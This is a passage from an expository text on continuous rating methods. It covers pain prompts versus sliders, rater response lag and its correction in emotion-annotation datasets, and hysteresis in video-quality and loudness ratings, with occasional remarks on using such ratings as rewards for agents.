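The reliability of a pain rating also depends on the stimulus that came before. Among people with a high tolerance for heat, *Effects of Contact‐Heat Stimulation Intensity on the Reliability of Subjective Pain Rating* (2026) found reliabilities of 0.72 to 0.82 for ratings of mild heat that followed other mild heat, and 0.64 to 0.75 for ratings of mild heat that followed a hotter stimulus. In a continuous trace, there is no break between one moment and the next, so raters can't start fresh as they can with separate stimuli.

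### What a prompt every minute misses

One clear advantage of prompts is that a short delay hardly matters. Suppose a patient needs two seconds to notice and report a change in pain. On a scale that stores 20 values a second, the change appears 40 values late. With a prompt every minute, the answer is out of date only if the pain changed in the two seconds before it, which happens with about one change in thirty.

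Ratings given only at prompts can miss brief changes in pain. If prompts come every 60 seconds, there is a one in three chance that one will fall during a 20-second burst of pain that starts at a random time.

For example, suppose a ten-minute procedure causes pain of 2 out of 10 throughout, except for a single 20-second burst at 8. The true peak is 8, and the true total, in points times minutes, is 2 × 9⅔ + 8 × ⅓ = 22. A researcher who prompts the patient once a minute gets ten ratings and adds them up.

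| | Highest rating | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 8 | 22 |
| A prompt catches the burst (1 in 3) | 8 | 26 |
| The prompts miss the burst (2 in 3) | 2 | 20 |
| Average over many such procedures | 4 | 22 |

The sum is wrong for every individual procedure but right on average. When a prompt falls during the burst, the burst counts as a full minute, three times its real length, which offsets the two times in three that it isn't counted at all. The highest rating can be too low but never too high, so its errors don't cancel. Collecting more patients brings the average sum closer to 22 but leaves the average peak at 4.

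The recorded peak also depends on how long the pain lasts. On average, it would have been 3 for a 10-second burst and 8 for a burst lasting a full minute. More bursts also raise the chance of catching at least one, to about 87 percent for five separate 20-second bursts at random times. A long procedure can therefore seem to have a worse peak than a short one merely because there were more chances to catch a burst.

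Pain during real procedures varies enough for this to matter. In the 2003 colonoscopy trial, patients' peak pain averaged about 8, while their average pain over the whole procedure was below 4. The computer also recorded movements between prompts, so it may have captured some of the short bursts if patients reported them unasked.

The calculation assumes that the timing of the prompts is unrelated to the timing of the pain. That would not hold in the two-minute heat test, because the first peak always comes at the start. If a researcher asked for ratings 30 and 90 seconds after the thermode reached its temperature, as on the colonoscopy schedule, both prompts would miss the 15-second peak and the steep rise in the last 15 seconds in every participant. The sum would then be too low however many people took part. Prompting at a random moment within each minute would remove this bias from the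 sum, but not from the peak rating.

Some effects can only be measured with continuous recording. *The impact of tetrahydrocannabinol on central pain modulation in chronic pain* (2025) measured how far pain drops when the temperature rises by one degree for five seconds and then goes back down. The researchers subtracted the highest rating during those five seconds from the lowest in the next ten. This requires two ratings within 15 seconds, and a prompt each minute could supply at most one, however the prompts were timed.

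Asking patients for the worst pain they felt during each stage of a procedure captures short bursts without a slider. In *Evaluation of Pain During Hysteroscopy Under Local Anesthesia* (2024), a study of 129 women whose doctors examined or operated inside the uterus with a thin camera, the doctor stopped after each stage to ask this question. However, the patient has to remember the stage, and her answer doesn't show how long the worst pain lasted, so nobody could work out the total pain from it.

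Electronic scales for patients keep all of this information. Medical Xpress' *Study tests reliability of more accurate measure of patient pain* (2009) reported that a study had established the reliability of the continuous pain score meter, a device for patients who stay awake during minor procedures. A later trial registration, ISRCTN's *Electronic continuous pain measurement versus Verbal Rating Scale in gynaecology*, says that researchers planned to calculate the peak, the average and the area under the curve for each patient's trace. The area is the continuous version of the sum in the table. Like an undiscounted return, it makes sense only if the ratings can meaningfully be added.

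### Patients as raters

Good pain ratings are harder to get from a patient during a colonoscopy than from a student with one hand in cold water. Nearly nine in ten patients in the 2003 trial received midazolam, a sedative that also weakens memory. The memory loss is a reason to ask during the procedure instead of afterwards, but a drowsy patient may also answer late or carelessly. The drug's effect changes during the procedure, so a 4 at the beginning and a 4 at the end may not stand for the same pain. Patients who received painkillers reported slightly more pain on average than those who didn't (3.7 against 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the patients who chose medication may already have differed from the others, so this comparison doesn't show how the drugs affected the ratings.

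A tired patient may forget to move the slider, whereas a prompt at least reminds them to make a new judgment. But 27 prompts are a lot for someone in pain. Prompting every ten seconds would catch every 20-second burst, but it would require about 160 prompts.

It also matters whether patients record the number themselves by moving a marker or say it to another person. Spoken ratings leave the hands free, and *Combined transcranial magnetic stimulation and electroencephalography reveals alterations in cortical excitability* (2023) used them because hand movements would have disturbed its measurements of muscle responses. In the hysteroscopy study, the doctor whose instruments were causing the pain also asked for the ratings. Some patients may play down their pain out of politeness, and others may exaggerate it in the hope that the doctor will be gentler or stop. In the colonoscopy trial, the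 patients who gave their ratings through the assistant may have had similar reasons to adjust them. Those patients may also have been the ones in the most pain or under the heaviest sedation, so mixing the two methods could add differences between patients' ratings that are unrelated to their pain.

Ratings are most likely to go missing when pain is worst. *Impact of anxiety levels on the perception of pain* describes hysteroscopies in which patients began without painkillers but could ask for intravenous drugs if the pain became too strong. The researchers asked for a rating of the procedure and another 20 minutes later, but they left out the second rating for anyone who had asked for drugs, because the drugs would have made it unreliable. This precaution was sensible, but it excluded the people who had probably suffered most. If eight out of ten patients would rate their pain at 3 and the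 other two at 9, but those two receive drugs and give no rating, the recorded mean is 3 instead of the true 4.2. The same bias occurs within a single procedure when a patient who has just received a sedative stops answering the prompts.

The end of a procedure is hard to record even when every patient answers. With a prompt every 60 seconds, the last rating comes on average half a minute before the instrument is out, and sometimes almost a full minute before. Procedures also differ in length, so the average rating at minute 20 combines patients who are nearly finished with patients who are halfway through, and leaves out anyone whose procedure is already over. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore aligned the traces at their ends and averaged each patient's last three minutes. They prompted once a minute, so one missed answer removes a third of the ratings requested for the ending.

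## Response lag

A two-second delay hardly matters when a patient rates pain once a minute, but it makes every value in a continuous trace two seconds late. Researchers can shift the values earlier, but they need to know by how much, and the delay varies with the event, the rater and the dial or slider used.

### What the rater does during the delay

Mariooryad and Busso (2013), in *Analysis and Compensation of the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, write that before the trace can change, a rater has to sense the event, perceive its emotional meaning, form a judgment and move the cursor. Combining the first two steps as noticing and adding the decision to move divides the lag into four parts: noticing, forming a judgment, deciding to move, and moving.

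An experiment on laughter gives some idea of what the early parts of the lag contribute. Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance*, gave 48 people short clips from a business networking event and asked them to hold down a key whenever a particular person was laughing. Some clips had only sound, some only video, and some both. The average of the key presses around the start of each laugh rose gradually rather than in a single step, because people did not all press at the same moment. Their timing agreed less when there was no sound.

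The same people also did an easier task, in which they held down a key while a circle was visible on the screen. This time the average rose much more steeply. Since the finger movement was the same in both tasks, the extra spread for laughter probably came from noticing and judging. (The steepness shows how well people's timing agreed. It doesn't show how late they were.)

Raters take longest to decide to move the slider when a feeling changes slowly. Suppose a rater tolerates errors of up to 5 points before correcting the slider, a range called the dead zone. If the rater's pleasure drops by 10 points a second, the decision takes half a second, but if it drops by 1 point a second, the decision takes five seconds, even with perfect attention and a fast hand.

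### A model with two numbers

A simple model sums up the four parts in two numbers. The dead time, d, is how long the trace doesn't move at all. The time constant, T, describes how slowly it approaches its new level once it has started to move. If x is the experience and y is the trace, then

T dy/dt = x(t − d) − y(t)

The right-hand side is the gap between what the rater felt d seconds ago and where the control is now. The trace closes this gap at a speed proportional to its size, so it moves quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If the experience jumps at time t₀, the share of the jump that has reached the trace by a later time t is

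1 − e^(−(t − t₀ − d)/T)

once the dead time is over.

For example, if d is 1 second, T is 2 seconds, and the experience jumps from 0 to 100 at second 10, the trace stays at 0 until second 11. It reaches 39 at second 12 and 63 at second 13, but doesn't reach 90 until about second 15.6. Moving the trace back by 1 second removes the dead time, so the rise starts at the right time, but the slow approach remains and the trace still doesn't reach 90 until about second 14.6.

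With a larger shift of 3 seconds (d + T), the trace instead begins to rise at second 8, two seconds before anything has happened. Whether this is a good compromise depends on how the experience changes. The table gives the shift that minimises the squared difference between trace and experience for the same imaginary rater.

| Change in the experience | Best shift | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
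| One sudden jump | 2.4 s | starts 1.4 s early, reaches 90 percent 3.2 s late |
| Long, steady rise | 3.0 s | none, once the trace has settled into the rise |
| Wave that repeats every 10 s | 2.4 s | swings only 62 percent as large as they should be |
| Wave that repeats every 4 s | 1.8 s | swings only 30 percent as large as they should be |

So two studies could measure different lags in the same person because one used a fast-changing film and the other a slow one. The last two rows also show that lag affects the height of a trace as well as its timing. A one-second burst of delight at 100 would appear in this rater's trace as a bump that peaks at only 39, one dead time after the burst ends, and takes several seconds to fade.

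In principle, researchers could undo both effects by rearranging the equation:

x(t − d) = y(t) + T dy/dt

At second 12 in the example, the trace is at 39 and rising by about 30 points a second. Adding 2 × 30 gives roughly 100, the correct value. But the formula also amplifies hand tremors. If a computer records ten values a second and the slider slips by 1 point between two of them, the slip changes the slope by 10 points a second, and the reconstructed experience is wrong by 20 points. Smoothing the trace first reduces this error but also blurs the sudden changes the formula is meant to restore.

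The model's smooth curve may fit a group better than it fits any one person. The viewer in the invented film trace moved the slider in a second or two and then stopped. Suppose each member of a large audience waits one second, then a further random time that averages two seconds, and then jumps straight to the new value. If the random waits are exponentially distributed, the audience's mean trace is exactly the curve calculated above. A time constant fitted to a mean trace therefore doesn't show how quickly anybody moved the slider.

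### How much the control adds

To measure how much of the lag comes from the control itself, researchers need a task that requires no judgment. Fayn and colleagues showed their sixty participants two numbers, labelled "interest" and "confusion", that changed every four seconds. Participants only had to read the numbers and move the controls to the same values. Everyone did the task twice, once with a pair of throttle levers and once with a mouse on a two-dimensional grid. The speed of the changes matters because a person with the lag from the example above would have covered only 78 percent of each change by the time the next one came.

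The throttles were clearly better than the mouse. At the moment the numbers changed, people using the mouse were about 12 points further from the new targets than people using the throttles (95 percent interval, about 10 to 14). Some of this gap may reflect people who were still moving the mouse toward the previous numbers. Mouse users also closed the distance more slowly, by about 3 points per second. More than nine in ten participants preferred the throttles.

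The two controls differed in several ways, though. With the throttles, each rating had its own hand and its own on-screen slider, while with the mouse, one hand gave both ratings on a grid. Someone who rates a single quality with a mouse might do almost as well as with a throttle. Fayn and colleagues also analysed distance from the target rather than delay, so their result can't be used to correct a lag in seconds. It does mean that a lag measured with one control may be wrong for another.

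### Measured lags

Most of the measurements come from researchers who train computers to recognise emotions. Their raters usually watch or listen to a recording of a person and continuously rate how negative or positive the person seems (valence) and how calm or active (activation, also called arousal).

*Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators* (Mariooryad and Busso, 2015) measured lag in the SEMAINE database, which contains recorded conversations where an operator played a happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic character to provoke emotional reactions from a volunteer. Raters later watched the volunteer and moved a mouse to trace one quality at a time. Mariooryad and Busso picked five moments with a clear change of expression and identified by hand when each of six raters responded. The average lag was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 seconds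 for valence, but individual lags ranged from under 1 second to almost 10. In five of the sixty cases, the rater didn't respond at all, and correcting for lag can't fix those.

They also estimated the lag from whole conversations by finding the shift at which the traces best matched measurements of the volunteers' faces. Nicolle and colleagues had earlier used correlations in a similar way on the same database.

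Another approach is to train a program to predict the trace, try different shifts, and keep the shift that gives the best predictions. Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, did this with speech from two collections. RECOLA contains five-minute recordings of French speakers working together remotely, and SEWA contains video calls between German speakers discussing a commercial. They also report the results of Huang and colleagues, who tuned the shift for an emotion-recognition competition in 2015.

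| Study | How the researchers estimated the lag | Activation | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariooryad and Busso | timed responses to five clear events by hand | 3.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Mariooryad and Busso | best match with facial movements, whole conversations | 4.6 s | 4.3 s |
| Nicolle and colleagues | highest correlation with facial movements | 4.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Huang and colleagues | shift that gave the best predictions | 4 s | 2 s |
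| Khorram and colleagues | shift that gave the best predictions from speech | 2.4 s | 2.0 s |

Part of the variation comes from what each method counts as lag. Timing a response by hand measures the dead time before the trace first moves. Matching whole curves also includes some of the slow approach that follows. On the SEMAINE recordings, curve matching gave lags about a second longer, as the model predicts for raters with a moderate time constant. But the five hand-picked events were also unusually clear, so raters may have responded to them faster than usual.

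The average lag for activation ranged from 1.6 to 4.4 seconds, depending on which of the five events was being rated. A single rater's lags varied more between events (a standard deviation of about 1.7 seconds) than different raters' lags did for a single event (about 1.3 seconds). A rater could also be quick on one scale and slow on the other for the same event. In one conversation, a rater took 1.9 seconds to change the activation trace and 6.9 seconds to change the valence trace, while another took 4.6 seconds for activation and 1.4 for valence.

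The estimated lag also depends on small decisions in the analysis. In their 2013 paper, Mariooryad and Busso sorted the ratings into two, three or four classes before matching them with the faces. For the same traces, the estimated lag for activation was 2.3 seconds with two classes, 2.8 with three and 3.9 with four. A lag of "about 3 seconds" is therefore best read as between 2 and 5 seconds.

These figures all describe people judging someone else's emotions, and other material can produce different lags. Responses to a predictable event can have almost no lag. For example, the Program Analyzer's listeners switched to indifference as soon as an announced commercial began.

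### Shifting the whole trace

The simplest correction is to choose one delay and shift every rating earlier by that amount. In a recording with 25 values a second, a shift of 3 seconds pairs each moment of the video with the rating stored 75 values later. This leaves the first 75 ratings without video and the last 75 moments of video without ratings, and researchers usually discard both. If the end of an episode matters, they can keep it by asking raters to continue for a few seconds after the video stops.

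A fixed shift is right only for events with an average lag. A shift of 3 seconds would place the average response to the fastest SEMAINE event 1.4 seconds before the event, and the average response to the slowest 1.4 seconds after it. For a robot that acts ten times a second, either error is 14 actions. The error would be worse for an announced commercial, because the shift would move listeners' loss of interest onto the last seconds of the programme they had been enjoying.

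Researchers can use cross-correlation to choose the shift from the data. They slide one curve along another in small steps, calculate the correlation at each, and keep the shift with the highest value. The second curve can be another person's trace, which lines the raters up with each other but, like averaging, leaves any lag they share. To remove the shared lag, researchers need a curve of the events themselves, such as the temperature of the thermode in a pain experiment.

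For emotions there is no thermometer, so Mariooryad and Busso used the face as a substitute. Software estimated 20 facial muscle movements and three angles of head rotation in every frame. They shifted the traces by anything from 0 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds, and at each step calculated the mutual information between face and trace. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They assumed that both followed a normal distribution. With a single trace, their formula then simplifies to

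I = −½ log(1 − R²)

where R is the correlation between the trace and the weighted combination of facial measurements that predicts it best. I is 0 if the face gives no information about the trace, and it grows as R approaches 1. The best shift under this assumption is therefore the one at which an ordinary linear regression from face to trace fits most closely. The 2013 version, which sorted the data into classes, could also detect relationships that aren't linear, but its results depended on the number of classes.

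In both versions, the mutual information rose as the shift increased from zero, levelled off and then slowly fell. Because the top of the curve was flat, many shifts fitted almost equally well. Mariooryad and Busso chose the shift at the start of the flat part, which favours short lags.

The method needs a measurement that is related to the rating. Using it, Mariooryad and Busso estimated a lag of about 10 seconds for traces of how powerful the volunteers seemed and about 1 second for traces of how predictable things seemed. The mutual information was very low in both cases, so these lags probably reflect the weak connection between the ratings and the face more than the raters' delay. The need for a related measurement would be a serious obstacle with agents. Researchers usually collect ratings of a robot because they don't know which features of its behaviour people care about, and without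 such a feature they have nothing to match the trace against.

### Whether a better estimate helps

Mariooryad and Busso tested the corrections by training programs to recognise emotions from the face or the voice. They divided the conversations into 1,049 stretches of speech, with a median length of 2.76 seconds, and averaged the ratings over each. With a lag of 3 seconds, much of the rating recorded during a stretch was a response to what came before it. They then grouped the averages into two to four classes and had the programs predict the class of each stretch for people who weren't in the training data.

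The table shows the results of one of these tests, in which the program used the face to choose between two classes based on activation and valence together.

| Correction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Fixed shift of 1 s | 59.5% |
| Fixed shift of 2 s | 62.9% |
| Fixed shift of 3 s | 63.1% |
| One lag for everyone, from mutual information | 63.0% |
| A separate lag for each rater, from mutual information | 61.0% |
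| Raters aligned with each other first, then one shared lag | 62.7% |

Without a correction, the program did no better than always guessing the larger class, which would have been right about 57 percent of the time. A plain 3-second shift did as well as any more elaborate method. Across all the tests with faces, the lag computed from mutual information did slightly better on average, but its lead over the 3-second shift was too small to rule out chance. With voices, a separate lag for each rater did best on average. *A Survey on Physiological Signal Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) mentions another study of the SEMAINE recordings in which a 2-second delay improved the results.

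The test is imperfect because shifting the ratings changes the class averages. Mariooryad and Busso had to form new classes for each correction, so the program was solving a slightly different problem every time. Shifting the ratings also didn't always improve the results. When the program used the face to judge activation alone, with two classes, a 3-second shift lowered the share of correct answers from 60.4 to 59.1 percent. Averaging over whole stretches of speech also hides errors of a few tenths of a second, which would matter if each rating had to be matched with a single action.

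Surprisingly, using a separate lag for each rater didn't help more, even though the raters differed so much. The estimates for valence ranged from 1.4 seconds for the fastest rater to 10.9 seconds for the slowest, but the slowest rater had averaged only 5.3 seconds in the hand-timed events. One explanation is that an estimate for a single rater is less accurate because it relies on less data, so a correction of 10.9 seconds may have made that rater's trace worse. When Mariooryad and Busso aligned the raters with each other, they limited the shifts to one second in either direction, which was too little to align people who were several seconds apart.

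Researchers have also tried letting the shift change during a recording. Mariooryad and Busso describe work by Nicolaou and colleagues, who stretched some parts of each trace and compressed others until the raters' curves lined up. This can handle a rater who is quick at one moment and slow at the next. But enough stretching will line up almost any two bumps, even ones with different causes. If one rater reacted to a joke and another to the groan that followed it, the method may treat both as the same reaction.

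### Calibration events

Vargas-Quiros and colleagues measured each person's lag directly. Each person's set of laughter clips included the same six: two with sound only, two with a picture only and two with both. A researcher had already marked when the laughter in these clips began and ended. They compared these marks with the key presses to get each person's average delay, then shifted all of that person's responses earlier by that amount. The correction was important because the average laugh lasted only 1.14 seconds, so someone with a longer lag would have pressed the key after the laugh was over.

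The same idea would work with agents. Researchers could include recordings in which a robot drops a cup at a known time, and measure how long each rater takes to move the slider. They wouldn't need to know which features of the robot's behaviour matter in general, only that everyone will disapprove of a dropped cup.

Six events don't give a precise average, however. If one person's lags vary as much as lags did in the SEMAINE recordings, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds, the average of six has a standard error of 0.7 seconds. Reducing that error to 0.2 seconds would take more than 70 calibration events. Pressing a key for laughter is a simpler task, so the lags in that study may have varied less.

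Calibration events also need to resemble the rest of the material. Events with an exact start tend to be clear and sudden, and people respond to those quickly. A lag measured from dropped cups would therefore be too short for ratings of a robot that gradually becomes clumsier. Even in the laughter study, people agreed less about when a laugh ended than about when it began. If they were also slower to release the key than to press it, shifting both times by the same lag would leave every laugh too long.

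Fatigue is another reason one average lag may not be enough. Mariooryad and Busso expect tired raters to respond more slowly, although they didn't measure this. If a rater's lag grew steadily from 2 seconds to 4 over an hour, a fixed shift of 3 seconds would be right on average but a second too long at the start and a second too short at the end. Researchers could detect the change by spreading calibration events over the session and comparing early ones with late ones. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues combined all six of their calibration events into one figure per person, which is reasonable for a session of about 45 minutes but would hide any slowing.

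### Learning the delay

Khorram and colleagues looked for a way to learn the delay and the emotion at the same time. Trying one shift after another, as they did for the estimates in the table of lags, requires training a new network for each shift and gives only one delay for the whole recording. For valence, every shift between 2 and 3.2 seconds gave equally good results, which they took as a sign that no single delay was correct.

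Khorram and colleagues' network first predicts the emotion from the sound, then delays this prediction by τ (tau) seconds. Training compares the delayed prediction with the raters' trace and adjusts the network in many tiny steps, but a shift by a whole number of samples can't change by a tiny amount. They therefore used a filter based on the sinc function, sin(πt)/(πt), which has a high peak in the middle and ripples that die away on both sides. The peak's position sets the delay, and moving it slightly changes the output slightly, so training can adjust τ along with the network's other parameters.

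Networks that learned a single delay found a

 plausible one most of the time. Khorram and colleagues trained twenty networks for each combination of dataset and rated quality, starting from random delays between 0 and 20 seconds. For activation in RECOLA, 80 percent ended up between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, which agreed with their earlier search. Only 45 percent did for valence in RECOLA, and 65 percent did for each quality in SEWA. The rest got stuck at delays where no small adjustment improved the result, so it is safer to train several networks and compare their delays.

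To let the delay vary, Khorram and colleagues had the network make several predictions, p₁, p₂ and so on, each with its own delay. The final prediction is a weighted average:

y(t) = w₁(t) p₁(t − τ₁) + w₂(t) p₂(t − τ₂) + …

The weights add up to 1 at every moment and depend on the sound, so the network can use a short delay for one kind of sound and a long one for another. Performance improved with more delays, up to about 8 for activation and 16 for valence. In SEWA, allowing delays longer than 7.5 seconds did not help further.

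The new network also beat an older one by the same group, which had no explicit delays but took in enough of the recording to make up for them. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, agreement between predicted and actual ratings of valence rose from 0.42 to 0.48 in RECOLA and from 0.34 to 0.43 in SEWA. For activation, it rose from 0.79 to 0.81 in RECOLA, and the gain in SEWA could have been due to chance. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the delays may not explain all of the improvement.

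Laughter provides more direct evidence that lag depends on the event. Khorram and colleagues varied the maximum delay the network could use and checked its predictions for laughter separately. Longer delays improved predictions for the recordings as a whole, but predictions for laughter got considerably worse once the maximum exceeded 2.5 seconds for activation or 1.5 seconds for valence. Raters apparently recognise laughter faster than the emotion in ordinary speech.

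The network may also need so many delays partly because lag differs between raters. It was trained on a single trace that combined six people's ratings. As with averaged dial curves, different lags would spread the response to one event over several moments, and the network would need several delays to reproduce it even if each person's lag stayed constant. The delays also depend only on the sound, so the network can't account for a rater getting tired. One way to separate these causes would be to train on individual traces, with the rater's identity and the time since the session began as extra inputs.

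For a reward model, the useful output would be the prediction made before the delay is applied, because the delay comes from the raters and not from the behaviour they were watching. But even a perfectly aligned trace contains less detail than its sampling rate suggests. When Khorram and colleagues removed all fluctuations faster than one cycle every two seconds, the traces' agreement with the originals fell by less than 1 percent. RECOLA stores 25 values a second, but little more than one a second would preserve nearly all of its detail. Some of this smoothness comes from combining six raters. If an individual's trace is similarly smooth, an agent that acts ten times a second will receive nearly the same rating for several actions in a row, even if researchers know the lag exactly.

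## Hysteresis: different ratings on the way up and on the way down

Suppose a researcher slowly sharpens a blurred picture and then blurs it again at the same speed. The viewer sees the same half-sharp picture twice. If the viewer rates it 45 while the picture is sharpening and 55 while it is blurring, the rating depends partly on what came before. This could be hysteresis, but ordinary lag could produce the same two numbers.

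### The ramp test

To tell lag from hysteresis, researchers can raise a stimulus at a steady speed, lower it at the same speed, and plot the rating against the stimulus instead of against time. A rater with neither lag nor hysteresis would trace the same line in both directions. A rater who lags reports an earlier value, which is too low while the stimulus rises and too high while it falls, so the two lines separate and form a loop. If the stimulus changes by r points a second and the total lag is L seconds, each line is off by rL points and the gap between them is 2rL points.

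The imaginary rater from the lag model runs 3 seconds late on a long ramp. At 2 points a second, the gap is 12 points. At 0.2 points a second, it is only 1.2. A gap that stays open however slow the ramp gets is hysteresis. (A dead zone can also cause such a gap.)

Lag always makes the rating higher on the way down than on the way up, but hysteresis can make it higher or lower. The table shows a lag of 3 seconds combined with a lasting gap of 6 points in either direction. A minus sign means the rating is lower on the way down.

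| Speed of the ramp | Lag alone | Lag plus hysteresis in the same direction | Lag plus hysteresis in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a second | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 point a second | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.2 points a second | 1.2 | 7.2 | −4.8 |

In the last column, lag and hysteresis cancel at 1 point a second, so a researcher who tested only that speed would wrongly conclude that the rater had neither. Separating the two effects requires testing several speeds. In this example, plotting the gap against the speed gives a straight line whose slope is twice the lag and whose value at zero speed is the hysteresis.

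However, the test can miss an influence of the past that lasts only a few seconds. Such an influence also shrinks on a slow ramp, because the recent past is then almost the same as the present. Another problem is that going from 0 to 100 at 0.2 points a second takes more than eight minutes, during which the rater may get bored or used to the stimulus. Researchers can check for this by running the ramp in the opposite order and by holding the stimulus constant for an equally long time.

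### Video quality

Digital video can look perfect one moment and break up the next, so television engineers want to know how viewers respond as the quality changes. Recommendation BT.500, the International Telecommunication Union's standard guide to testing picture quality, includes a method called single stimulus continuous quality evaluation. Viewers watch one video at a time, without an undistorted copy for comparison, and move a slider to show how good the picture looks.

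Hamberg and de Ridder (1997), in *Continuous assessment of time-varying image quality*, varied the blur of a picture over time, so they knew the physical stimulus behind every slider position. With ordinary video, the true quality is harder to establish. De Ridder and Hamberg (1997), in *Continuous Assessment of Image Quality*, cut a sequence into very short fragments, played each one forwards and backwards, and had people rate it separately. No earlier video leads into an isolated fragment, so its rating can serve as a baseline for the continuous trace. They concluded that viewers could follow changes in quality almost instantaneously, which suggests that earlier video had no large effect on the ratings of that sequence.

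The order of good and bad moments does affect judgments of a whole video. For *Time-varying Image Quality* (1999), Hamberg and de Ridder collected slider ratings of a three-minute sequence and overall ratings of segments lasting 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. Their model calculates the overall rating as a nonlinear average of the slider ratings, in which each moment's weight shrinks exponentially with its age. In such a model, a video that gets better scores higher than one that gets worse, even if both have the same slider ratings in opposite order. This order effect in the overall rating can occur without any hysteresis in the slider trace.

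Seshadrinathan and Bovik (2011), in *Temporal Hysteresis Model of Time Varying Subjective Video Quality*, reported hysteresis in viewers' moment-by-moment ratings. They showed 38 people 150 distorted versions of ten short videos. Viewers moved a mouse along a scale from "Bad" to "Excellent" during each video and gave a single overall rating afterwards. The moment-by-moment ratings fell sharply when the quality dropped and recovered more slowly when it improved. Seshadrinathan and Bovik attribute this to viewers' memory of the bad passage.

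Their model starts with g(t), the quality that a computer program calculates for each moment of the video. It uses the program's scores from the τ seconds before and after that moment:

x(t) = the lowest g in the previous τ seconds

y(t) = an average of g over the next τ seconds, with most of the weight on the lowest values

g′(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)x(t)

The mean of the adjusted score, g′, predicts the overall rating of the video. Seshadrinathan and Bovik set τ to 2 seconds and α to 0.8. Their printed equation for x takes the minimum of earlier values of x, so x would never change from its starting value. The version here follows the paper's description in words instead.

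As an illustration, suppose the quality is 80 throughout, except for a fault between seconds 5 and 6, when it is 20.

| Second | Quality, g | Memory, x | Next two seconds, y | Adjusted score, g′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 32 |
| 5.2 | 20 | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| 7 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 68 |
| 9 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

One second after the fault ends, the score is still 12 points too low. But the score also drops a second before the fault begins, because y depends on what happens later. That is acceptable in a program that grades finished videos, but it can't describe what a live viewer does. Used as a reward, the score would penalise an agent for what it did before the mistake.

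The evidence for the memory term is fairly weak. Adjusting the scores did raise their rank correlation with viewers' overall ratings, from 0.70 to 0.73 for one well-known program, SSIM, and from 0.79 to 0.84 for another, MOVIE. But Seshadrinathan and Bovik got similar results with any α above 0.5, and the memory term disappears as α approaches 1, so much of the improvement may come from giving extra weight to the worst moments. They illustrate the slow recovery with only two videos, comparing the viewers with a program's estimate of quality, which may be wrong. No video lasted longer than ten seconds, which is too short to include a slow ramp.

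The model wouldn't show lasting hysteresis in a ramp test anyway. It uses only data from within two seconds of the present, so on a ramp of 0.2 points a second, the gap between the upward and downward ratings would be less than half a point. *Modeling the Time-Varying Subjective Quality of HTTP Video Streams With Rate Adaptations* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2014) also names hysteresis as a difficulty in predicting ratings of streamed video. It uses a Hammerstein–Wiener model, which passes its input through a fixed curve, then a filter that remembers recent values, then another fixed curve. If the filter's memory fades, the gap in this model also closes on a slow ramp. Video researchers therefore use "hysteresis" for an effect that can be just short-term memory.

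Ratings that fall quickly and recover slowly can still bias an agent's return in a way that ordinary lag doesn't. Gros and Chateau (2001), in *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality*, found different time constants for sudden improvements and sudden drops in the quality of telephone speech, with a time constant of about 10 seconds for large drops. Suppose a rater lags by 2 seconds when quality falls and by 6 seconds when it rises. If quality falls and then rises by the same amount at 2 points a second, the ratings are 4 points too high on the way down and 12 points too low on the way up, so they average 4 points too low. With equal lags, the errors would have cancelled and the return would have been right.

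### Rising and falling tones

Loudness is a better test than video because researchers can set the level of a tone exactly. Canévet and Scharf published experiments on this in 1990, and Susini, McAdams and Smith (2007) summarise the findings of this line of research in *Loudness asymmetries for tones with increasing and decreasing levels*. When a tone gets steadily louder, its loudness at each level is close to that of a constant tone at the same level. When it gets steadily quieter, its loudness drops faster and falls below that of a constant tone at the same level, especially below 40 decibels. This effect is called decruitment. A 40-decibel tone at the end of a 20-second fall from 70 decibels can sound only about a quarter as loud as the same tone on its own.

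Lag can't explain decruitment, because a late rating of a falling tone would be too high. Lag also matters most in fast changes, but decruitment disappears when the fall takes only one second. But in many of these experiments, listeners rated the beginning and end of the tone separately, so the results don't show what happens in a continuous trace.

An earlier study, *Global and Continuous Loudness Estimation of Time-Varying Levels* (Susini, McAdams and Smith, 2002), did record traces. Nineteen people listened to tones that stayed at 60 decibels for three seconds, rose to 80, fell back to 60 and stayed there for another three seconds. The rise and fall each took 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Listeners rated the loudness with a slider and, in another part of the experiment, with a weighted lever that got harder to push the further they moved it.

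The average lag was 0.9 seconds with the slider and 1.1 with the lever. The difference between the ratings of rising and falling tones grew as the ramps got slower. Lag should have the opposite effect, because a lag of 0.9 seconds should produce a gap of about 7 decibels with the 5-second ramps but only about 2 with the 20-second ramps. With the slider, listeners also rated the last three seconds lower than the first three, although both were at 60 decibels, whereas lag would have made the final ratings too high. This drop was larger with longer ramps.

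Ratings of rising and falling tones differed more with the lever than with the slider. The same people had heard the same tones, so part of the difference must come from how they reported the loudness rather than from how loud the tones seemed. The lever took continuous effort, but a separate seven-and-a-half-minute test found no systematic effect of fatigue.

In the 2007 study, fifteen people rated the same kinds of tones with the slider. Susini and colleagues compared how far the ratings rose from the start to the peak with how far they fell from the peak to the end. The fall was slightly larger on average for the three slower ramps, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Six more people heard the tones in both orders, rising then falling and falling then rising. They also tended to report a larger fall, but again the difference wasn't significant. These samples are too small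 to rule out modest hysteresis. The tones also never went below 60 decibels, so strong decruitment was unlikely.

The researchers also checked whether people kept moving the slider out of habit after the tone had changed direction or stopped. If so, the rises and falls in the trace should last longer than those in the tone. With 10- and 20-second ramps, they lasted about as long as the tone's. With faster ramps, both the rises and the falls lasted longer in the trace than in the tone, which Susini and colleagues attribute to reaction time.

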